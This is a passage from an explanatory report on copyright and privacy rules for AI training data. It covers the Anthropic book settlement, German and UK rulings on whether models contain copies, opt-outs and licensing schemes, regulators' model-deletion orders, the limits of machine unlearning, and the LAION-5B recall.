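Neither ruling on piracy binds other courts, but their disagreement matters for other dataset rules. If acquiring data is a separate act, an authority can penalise it without examining the model, but if it is only a step in training, a developer with a good enough use for the data may escape liability.

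### The terms of the Anthropic settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before the piracy claim reached trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the main terms:

- The settlement covers 482,460 listed books. Each has a standard book number or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time.
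- The owners share about $3,000 per book, before legal fees and costs.
- Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies of those books.
- The owners give up their claims about past copying and training. They keep any claims about the output of Anthropic's models, and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Some authors wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, but the judge held that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had also said that it did not use any part of the two pirated collections to train a commercially released language model. If that is right, the company is paying $1.5 billion over files that were not used to train its commercial models.

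The risk was large because many books were involved and American law sets damages per work, usually at least $750 and up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. For the listed books, the total could have been from about $362 million to $72 billion, regardless of how capable or profitable the model was.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the final payment at about $3,127 per claimed book, after the judge cut the lawyers' fees to $101.5 million. By default, authors split the money equally with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, could receive about $21 million.

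Appeals may delay the payments. Lawyers outside the class's legal team filed two appeals over fees in August 2026, and a class member filed a third, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits.

### Whether a model contains copies

GEMA, the German society that collects fees for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics, such as the chorus of "Atemlos", and received them, sometimes slightly changed. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics.

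Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court found the lyrics were physically fixed in the model's parameters, because a user could extract them, and that people could read them through the chat window. The court considered it irrelevant that the parameters do not store the words as text, and it rejected OpenAI's objection that the model merely strings likely words together.

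The court reached its conclusion without knowing exactly what was in the training data. A long passage repeated almost word for word is much stronger evidence that a text was used in training than a membership inference test, but this evidence is available only for material that the model can reproduce.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, both in the model and in its output, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how much it earned from the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need filters, licences or retraining to comply. A filter would block the output but leave the copy in the model, so it might not be enough under the court's reasoning. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, which sent the case to the Munich Higher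 Regional Court.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a different question. Getty Images had accused Stability AI of copying millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The remaining claim was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy", namely the model, into the country.

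Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)". The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had found that ChatGPT's model could reproduce particular songs. An English court might also reach a different result for such a model. In December 2025 the High Court let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

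The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v. Suno*. Suno, an American company, had trained its music generator on six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It had downloaded the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes how GEMA gave the generator each song's lyrics, title and style, but no melody, and repeated each prompt between four and 176 times. The court found that the output matched the originals too closely and for too long to be a coincidence.

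Some of these tunes took up to 176 attempts to generate, which suggests that ordinary users would rarely hear them. The number of attempts helps Suno less on the question of whether the model contains the tunes, because chance is very unlikely to produce a long, recognisable melody in 176 attempts. However, the prompts included the complete lyrics, which may have pushed the model towards the right rhythm. This could matter if Suno appeals.

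The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. Reed Smith (2026) explains that it applied American law and rejected fair use because Suno's output closely resembled the songs, a resemblance nobody had shown in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. Only collecting societies such as GEMA can sue this way in Germany over copying abroad. Suno also argued that publishing the EU's summary of training content satisfied its copyright duties, but the court disagreed. The judgment is not final.

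### Building a dataset in the EU

EU law has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections. The first is for research organisations, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. The second, in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, is open to everyone, including companies. It lets them copy works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved this use. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable.

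The Hamburg case tested both exceptions. It concerned LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures, with descriptions. While building the list, the German non-profit LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website to check that the description matched it. The site's terms prohibited automatic downloads.

On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim. The court explained in its press release that building the dataset already counted as applied research, because it was a methodical step towards later knowledge. Companies could use the dataset too, but none had a decisive influence over LAION. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the court also found that a reservation in ordinary language on the agency's website was not a sufficient opt-out. Kneschke appealed, and CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, reports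 that the Federal Court of Justice will hear the case.

The ruling could let companies benefit from collections they could not lawfully have built themselves. But LAION's list contains links to pictures, so a company that trains on the pictures must download its own copies. The research exception would not cover those copies, and the company would have to respect opt-outs.

### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

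*Like Company v. Google*, brought by a Hungarian news publisher, is the first case on generative AI before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges have begun deliberating but have not ruled, and the opinion does not bind them.

Advocate General Szpunar recommends that the Court of Justice of the European Union refuse to answer the two questions about training. There is no evidence that Google trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles, and the publisher's right covers only "online use", which in Szpunar's view does not include training. Szpunar nevertheless considers training generally lawful under the Article 4 exception, according to the court's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

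*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes some of these views as provisional. They are still more favourable to developers than the Munich rulings, which do not apply the exception to works that a model has memorised. If the judges follow his advice and leave the training questions unanswered, German courts will have no binding ruling on which approach is right.

According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar sets two limits. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not take works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs.

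Most of the opinion concerns answers that a chatbot writes after fetching a news article from the web. Such an answer can infringe copyright if the chatbot bypassed a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. A rule on training data would not cover these articles, because the chatbot fetches them after training.

### Opt-outs

The most common opt-out is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages that named crawlers should not fetch. Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting that lets a site refuse AI training without disappearing from Google's search results. Terms of use in ordinary language might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

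This seems to contradict the Hamburg court, but LAION downloaded Kneschke's photograph in 2021, when software was much worse at reading legal terms. If the standard rises with the technology, the same sentence on a website could be ineffective one year and binding a few years later. A developer would then have to record when it collected each page and what its crawler could interpret at the time.

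OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training, which should make owners' wishes clearer. However, a robots.txt opt-out applies to a website, whereas copyright applies to a work, so a journalist who blocks crawlers on one site cannot block them from a copy that someone else posts on another. An opt-out also has no effect on a model already trained on the page.

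Rights holders earn nothing from an opt-out unless it leads to a deal. Compliance is also hard to verify. A site can tell from its logs whether a crawler fetched a page after the site refused permission, but only if the crawler identified itself. Szpunar points rights holders to the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires, but these are currently too vague for most sites to tell whether their opt-out was respected.

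### Individual and collective licences

In an individual deal, the developer negotiates with one rights holder and usually pays a fixed sum. Google's yearly payment to Reddit is one example. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a different kind of deal, in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for three years of use and the author would get half. The $5,000 would buy permission for future training, and it is more than Anthropic is paying per book for past piracy.

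The contract determines how the rights holder can check what the developer does. A publisher that delivers the files knows exactly what the developer received, and it can ask for a right to inspect the developer's records. But it cannot easily tell whether the developer kept training on the books after the licence expired.

Collective licences suit works with many owners. A collecting society licenses its members' works together, collects the fee and divides the money among them. In 2024 GEMA proposed charging providers of generative AI 30% of their net income, plus payment for later use of the generated music. In July 2026 it began offering PLAI, a ready-made dataset of about 178,000 recordings with descriptions and the necessary rights. Reed Smith reports that PLAI has one customer so far.

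A licence fee set as a share of income is easy to check in the accounts, but it does not show whose music the developer used. To address this, the Swedish music rights society STIM launched a licence in September 2025 that requires companies to use attribution software. The software estimates which songs influenced each output, and STIM can use these estimates to divide the money. The estimation method therefore matters as much to a songwriter as the overall fee.

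*Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) asks whether Nordic collecting societies may charge for uses that EU exceptions already permit without payment. If Szpunar is right, a developer that trains on lawfully accessible songs needs no licence unless the owners have opted out. A society would therefore have to ensure that its members' works carry valid opt-outs before it could expect anyone to pay. GEMA had declared a general reservation of rights before it sued OpenAI.

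### India's proposed compulsory licence

A compulsory licence removes the need to negotiate, because rights holders cannot refuse. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and would pay a share of revenue to a central body once they earned money from the model. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and the central body would pass the money to creators through collecting societies.

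The committee published this as a proposal for consultation, so it created no duties. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception for text and data mining that rights holders could opt out of.

India's fee would be based on revenue, which would be simpler to verify than the number of works because an auditor can find it in a company's accounts. Dividing the money would be harder. If a developer earned $10 billion and the rate were 1%, the collecting body would receive $100 million, or $5 per work if it divided the money equally among 20 million works. To pay more for the works that mattered most, it would need detailed records of the training data, and the fee would no longer be simple to administer.

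A scheme like India's might not be lawful in the EU. A Belgian law gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms even after they have transferred their other rights to a producer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports Szpunar's opinion of 19 November 2026 that EU law in principle allows a country to separate the right to payment from the right to give permission. But creators must still be able to permit a use for free, and press publishers must be able to refuse. India's plan would take away that power to refuse. The Belgian case does not concern AI training, so it is only a rough guide.

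| Model | Who pays | Base of the payment | Main check on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deal | The developer, to one rights holder | Usually a fixed sum, sometimes per work | Delivery records and any inspection rights in the contract |
| Collective licence | The developer, to a collecting society | Often a share of income | Accounts, and in Sweden attribution software |
| EU opt-out | Nobody, unless it leads to a deal | None | Website logs and public summaries |
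| India's proposal | Any developer that earns money from its model | A share of revenue | Accounts |

The UK government has not chosen between these approaches. In its August 2026 reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, it said it would not change copyright law until it was confident the changes would work. It is reviewing how creators can control the use of their works and monitoring the market for licences.

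### The economic arguments

Developers' main economic argument is that asking permission costs too much. In *The Battle for Data*, a brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, Biga (2026) warns that requiring a licence for every work would give too many people a veto, so that nobody could use the data well. The brief concludes that the EU should keep its opt-out system. Meta paid for the research and would benefit from that outcome.

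Biga estimates that unrestricted training could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035. Opt-outs would preserve €942 billion of that compared with a system that required prior permission, and forgo the other €258 billion. The estimate assumes that a duty to get permission would slow AI development substantially, and it depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. Biga also argues that developers would move to countries with looser rules. But if they did, Europeans could probably still use the resulting models, and much of the economic gain from AI presumably comes from using it.

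The Anthropic settlement offers some evidence on the cost of finding rights holders. For 99.5% of the listed books, the administrator sent potential owners notices that were not returned, and owners claimed 91.3% of all listed books. The estimated cost was about $15 million, or $31 per book. That is affordable when each book brings in $3,000, so the problem of too many owners looks much less serious for published books than Biga implies.

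Cost is still a serious obstacle to licensing web pages. At $31 per document, contacting the owners of the roughly 5.9 billion documents in a collection the size of Olmo 3's would cost more than $180 billion. Many owners would also be impossible to find. A licensing duty for books, recorded music and news archives would therefore be more practical than one for everything online.

Rights holders argue that developers profit from their work and then compete with them. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls for appropriate payment both for training and for reproducing songs. Biga replies that copyright still protects creators when a model's output copies their work. That does not address Chhabria's concern that AI-generated books can take away sales without copying anything. The size of that effect is still an open factual question, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because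 they did not have the evidence.

Biga also warns that early fees could weaken the AI industry before it has profits to share. This is a better argument against large fixed payments than against a share of revenue, which a developer pays only once it has sales. Fixed payments also favour the largest companies, since a start-up cannot match Google's payment to Reddit. A revenue share could still hurt a company that has high sales but is losing money.

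### Copyright as a model for other dataset rules

*Bartz* shows that a rule on data can cost a developer a great deal of money even if the model stays on the market and nobody has found a fault in it. This was possible because the books had registration numbers, which let the court identify the works the case covered, and because the law set damages for each work. The owners also had a financial reason to sue, and American procedure gave them access to Anthropic's internal records, which showed how much it had downloaded.

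Other cases failed for lack of such evidence. Getty could not show that Stability AI had trained its model in the UK, and Szpunar considers Like Company's training claim hypothetical because nothing shows that Google used its articles. To enforce any dataset rule, a regulator would need a similar right to see company records. It would also have to decide in advance whether the rule covers training abroad.

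Private lawsuits are a poor way to control dangerous data. A novelist has a reason to find out whether a developer copied their book, but the owner of a laboratory manual may willingly license it to anyone who pays, even if it would help someone make a weapon. The people at risk could not sue for infringement because they do not own the rights. A government would have to enforce restrictions on dangerous data, as the proposals for controlling virus data assume.

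Copyright cases also provide almost no evidence about whether data rules make models safer. Courts ask whether the developer had permission and whether its use of the work harmed the market. A developer can therefore owe thousands of dollars for pirating a children's story but owe no damages for infringement when it trains on a licensed description of a nerve agent. If Anthropic's statement about its training data is correct, destroying the pirated books will not change how any of its commercial models behave.

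## Penalties when a dataset breaks the rules

The Anthropic settlement requires the company to destroy pirated books but does not affect its models. Regulators have more options, and can order whoever holds an unlawful dataset to correct it, withdraw it from circulation or delete it. They can also impose a fine or order the developer to delete every model trained on the data.

| Order | What it achieves | What it leaves in place |
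|---|---|---|
| Correct the dataset | Later models learn from better data | Earlier models and old copies of the dataset |
| Withdraw the dataset | New developers cannot easily get it | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Delete the dataset | The holder can no longer leak it or train on it | Models already trained on it |
| Pay a fine | Breaking the rule becomes less profitable | The data and the models |
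| Delete the models | The developer loses what it gained from the data | Copies of the models that other people hold |

### Why a model keeps what it learned

Deleting a dataset does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it, because the developer stores them separately from the data. Suppose a company's simple program learns to guess salaries by storing the average of four salaries (£30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £120,000), which is £60,000. If the company later erases the highest earner's record, the program will still guess £60,000 until the company recalculates the average to get £40,000.

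A company can subtract one person's contribution from an average, but not from a neural network, because each training step starts from parameters that all the earlier steps have shaped. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find one training example in a model's parameters and cleanly delete it. The dependable method is to train a new model without that example, which is often too expensive for a large model.

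How much training a developer must redo depends on when it used the bad data. Everything after mid-training made up less than 1% of Olmo 3's training tokens, so a developer who had saved a copy of the model at that point could redo the later stages with fairly little compute. Bad pretraining data could mean starting again. A method called SISA reduces the work by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each. Deleting a record then means retraining only one of the 20. But the developer must choose this design before training, and it does not suit a large language model that learns from all its data together.

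Even full retraining has limits. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something very like him, because models generalise from other material.

Deletion can also expose other people's data. Suppose a company publishes the median of seven salaries. Four are real employees' salaries of £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, and an attacker has planted three fake ones of £100,000. The median is £50,000. If the attacker gets two of the fake salaries deleted, the median falls to £40,000. Deleting the third lowers it to £35,000, which is halfway between £40,000 and the next salary down, so the attacker now knows that three employees earn £50,000, £40,000 and £30,000. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct nearly all the training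 data by requesting their deletion, even if the company retrains perfectly each time.

### What unlearning can undo

Machine unlearning tries to get the result of retraining by adjusting the existing model:

$$U(A(D), F) \approx A(D \setminus F)$$

Here *D* is the full dataset, *F* is the part to forget, and $D \setminus F$ is the dataset without *F*. The training process is *A*, and the unlearning method is *U*. One common unlearning method trains the model to get worse at predicting the text in *F* while trying to preserve its other abilities.

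Current unlearning methods mostly stop a model from repeating information but leave the information in the model. The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* found no method that reliably matched retraining. It also warns that a model can do well on the usual tests while the information can still be recovered from it.

An experiment in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) supports that warning. The researchers used unlearning methods to make a Llama 2 model forget facts about fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on those facts again. With standard methods, the model relearned them quickly. Fine-tuning can teach any model new facts, so the baseline is a model retrained without them, which learned them more slowly. The result for the researchers' own method fell between the two.

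A model can also reconstruct a removed fact from facts it retains. If unlearning removes the fact that Anna lives in Turin but leaves the facts that Anna lives with Marco and that Marco lives in Turin, the model can still infer Anna's city. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that popular unlearning tests overlook this kind of reconstruction.

Suppression may be enough for someone whose address a chatbot keeps repeating, provided the company controls access to the model. It is a poor remedy for a model with public weights, because users can remove an output filter or fine-tune the model.

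Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not make unlawful training lawful, just as returning stolen goods does not undo a theft. The argument is convincing where the law forbids the copying itself. But they also assume that training on copyrighted work without permission is unlawful, and the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both ruled for the developer on that point.

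### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models since 2019. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC ordered the consultancy to delete any algorithm derived even partly from that data.

- Everalbum, January 2021. The company used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent. It had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms built even partly with unlawfully collected data.
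- WW International, March 2022. The company, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through its Kurbo app without their parents' consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.
- Rite Aid, December 2023. The pharmacy chain's face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC banned it from using such surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them.
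- Avast, February 2024. The antivirus company had sold users' browsing records through a subsidiary. It had to pay $16.5 million and delete the records and the algorithms the subsidiary had derived from them.

In 2023 the FTC also sought model deletion from Amazon's Ring and an education technology company, according to CyberScoop. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, observes that the remedy has spread beyond cases of unlawfully collected data. In the Rite Aid case, for example, much of the harm came from how stores used the system.

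Deleting the model prevents the company from keeping the benefit of its unlawful conduct, as the World Privacy Forum argued about Everalbum. Suppose unlawful data saves a developer $10 million in licence fees, and the chance of being caught is 10%. An order to delete only the data costs the developer almost nothing once training is finished. A fine would have to exceed $100 million to make the average loss larger than the saving. Losing a model worth $200 million would also be enough, at an average loss of $20 million, but losing one worth $5 million would not. The severity of model deletion therefore depends on the model's value rather than on the harm.

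None of these orders concerned a large general-purpose model, so there is little evidence of how the remedy would work on one. The remedy is also hard to enforce. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that an outsider cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model. The weights are quick to copy, and further training can disguise them, so the FTC depends on the company's sworn statement unless it supervises the company closely.

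The agency now seems less keen on the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Law360 reports that the settlement required neither a payment nor deletion. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai nevertheless told the FTC in April that it had deleted the three million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

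Other countries can order model deletion too. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator told Alipay to destroy a scoring model built from Kakao Pay users' data.

### The three scenarios in Opinion 28/2024

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) advises them on models trained unlawfully on personal data. An authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, given the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of compliance. An authority can also consider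 whether retraining would fix the problem.

The opinion then considers whether anyone may go on using the model:

1. The model retains personal data, and the developer uses the model itself. If the authority orders the developer to delete that data, the developer can no longer process it in the model either. Otherwise, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful.
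2. The model retains personal data, and another company uses it. That company must make an appropriate check of where the data came from. It cannot plausibly claim ignorance if a court or authority has already found a breach.
3. The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model's operation, so the unlawful training should not affect later use.

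The third scenario applies only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from the model, or of getting it through prompts, is insignificant. A presentation by the board's staff describes this bar as high (EDPB, 2025), and a developer cannot meet it just by calling its model anonymous.

The third scenario is still generous to developers. A company could teach its model a great deal of medicine by unlawfully training it on a million patients' records, then keep using the model if no patient's data remained in it. The authority could penalise the original training, so the company would not necessarily profit. But the opinion does not specify how large a penalty should be, and it leaves most decisions to national authorities, which may treat similar models differently.

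### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Under a new Article 88bis, companies could develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", which lets them use personal data without consent unless people's rights outweigh the company's reasons. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that many developers already rely on this basis, although its legality is disputed.

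The privacy campaign group noyb (2026) says that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen disagrees, because the balancing test is part of the existing rule and would remain. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), supports Cornelißen's reading, because it made an exception where people's rights outweigh the company's interest, particularly if those people are children. Either way, authorities would probably find fewer datasets unlawful merely because the developer lacked consent.

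The larger change to penalties concerns sensitive data, such as health records. The Council would tolerate it in training data only if it got there incidentally. A developer who found some would have to erase it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The earlier draft also allowed this alternative when erasure would take clearly disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model.

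This is realistic about unlearning, but it could reward developers for building models that are expensive to retrain. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) says the Council's changes would at least require regular checks and full documentation of the safeguards. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

### The recall of LAION-5B

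LAION-5B, the list of image links in the Hamburg copyright case, is a useful test of whether anyone can recall a training dataset. In December 2023, Thiel's Stanford report identified 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child abuse images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION took the dataset offline immediately, before any authority ordered it to.

LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008, by matching the dataset against lists from child protection organisations, and released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million, so a 4,000-item sample like the one China requires would almost certainly have missed them all.

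The cleaning seems to have worked for known images, but the recall was much less complete. LAION distributed links, so taking down its list did not delete pictures from the original websites or from the computers of people who had downloaded them. LAION asked users to switch to the new version, and they could compare the two lists to find entries to delete. Nobody could check whether users switched or deleted anything, and there appears to be no count of the surviving copies.

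Models trained on the original dataset also remained available. Thiel had recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, unless they had safeguards. Runway, which hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024 and said it was retiring old research models as planned. Other people already had copies, and a mirror appeared on Hugging Face.

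Retraining without the illegal images would probably not have made the generator safe, because a model that has learned about children and adult pornography separately may be able to combine them. Bogen and colleagues therefore say that removing abuse imagery may be necessary but is not sufficient.

### Data and developers outside a regulator's reach

LAION was a known organisation that wanted to cooperate, but many dataset holders are unknown and unwilling to cooperate. Someone can upload a dataset anonymously, and a volunteer project may have no legal owner for a regulator to fine. The regulator can then only ask the hosting platform to remove the files. After a Danish rights group had the pirated Books3 collection removed from a major host in 2023, copies remained available elsewhere. In 2021, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found that even academic researchers were still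 using two image datasets of people, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, well after their creators had withdrawn them in 2019.

Dataset holders abroad can refuse to comply. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs for its face-search service. The French regulator fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and says EU law does not apply to it. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria accusing the company of ignoring European regulators.

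The usual reply is that few companies can afford to train the largest models, and these companies need customers in regulated markets. A developer that moves its training abroad still has to meet EU law if it offers its service to Europeans. Restricting access to a market can be effective. After Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service there, then restored it about a month later with clearer notices and a way to object to training.

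This is a good argument for rules on privacy and copyright at the largest companies, but a much weaker one for models with public weights. When the Italian regulator acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download its models from other websites. Market access also gives a regulator no leverage over someone who privately trains a small model on dangerous data. Controlling access to such data is more promising than punishing misuse afterwards.

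There is little good evidence on what these rules cost small developers and public archives. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports a claimed saving of €5 billion by 2029, but this covers the whole package, including its cookie rules. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 5.9 billion documents, having people review the 5.9 million false alarms at a minute each and $20 an hour would cost roughly $2 million. That expense could force a volunteer archive to close, but would be minor for a leading developer.

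Child protection organisations helped LAION by supplying lists of known material, which also spared its staff from looking at the images. Regulators could offer similar help to archives and give them time to correct an honest mistake before imposing a fine.

### Punishing the holder or the developer

Acting against the data holder can protect many people at once, because withdrawing the dataset stops all later developers from downloading it. This also works before anyone has trained a model. But many holders have little money, and fining them does not take away what developers have already gained. In the OkCupid case, the company that shared the photos paid nothing, while the company that received them gave up its models, although nobody had accused it of breaking the law.

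Developers of large models usually have more money than dataset creators and a business to protect, so penalties on them should deter more. They are also the only ones who can retrain or delete the model. But losing the whole model would be excessive if the developer relied on a false licence label or found one unlawful document among billions. A regulator could instead require the developer to leave the data out of its next version and suppress it in the meantime. Suspending or deleting the model is much easier to justify if the developer knew the data was unlawful, or if the data gives the model a dangerous ability. Suspension is the milder of the two, and drug regulators already use it.

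Ordering a developer to delete a model may achieve little once the developer has released the weights, because it can't erase the copies other people have. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model it was later ordered to delete.

A public register of withdrawn datasets would make penalties on both groups fairer. It could list the affected versions and their cryptographic fingerprints, so developers could check their files before training. A developer who trained on a version after it was listed could hardly claim not to have known. Checking fingerprints would miss altered copies, but it would identify developers who keep using the old files.
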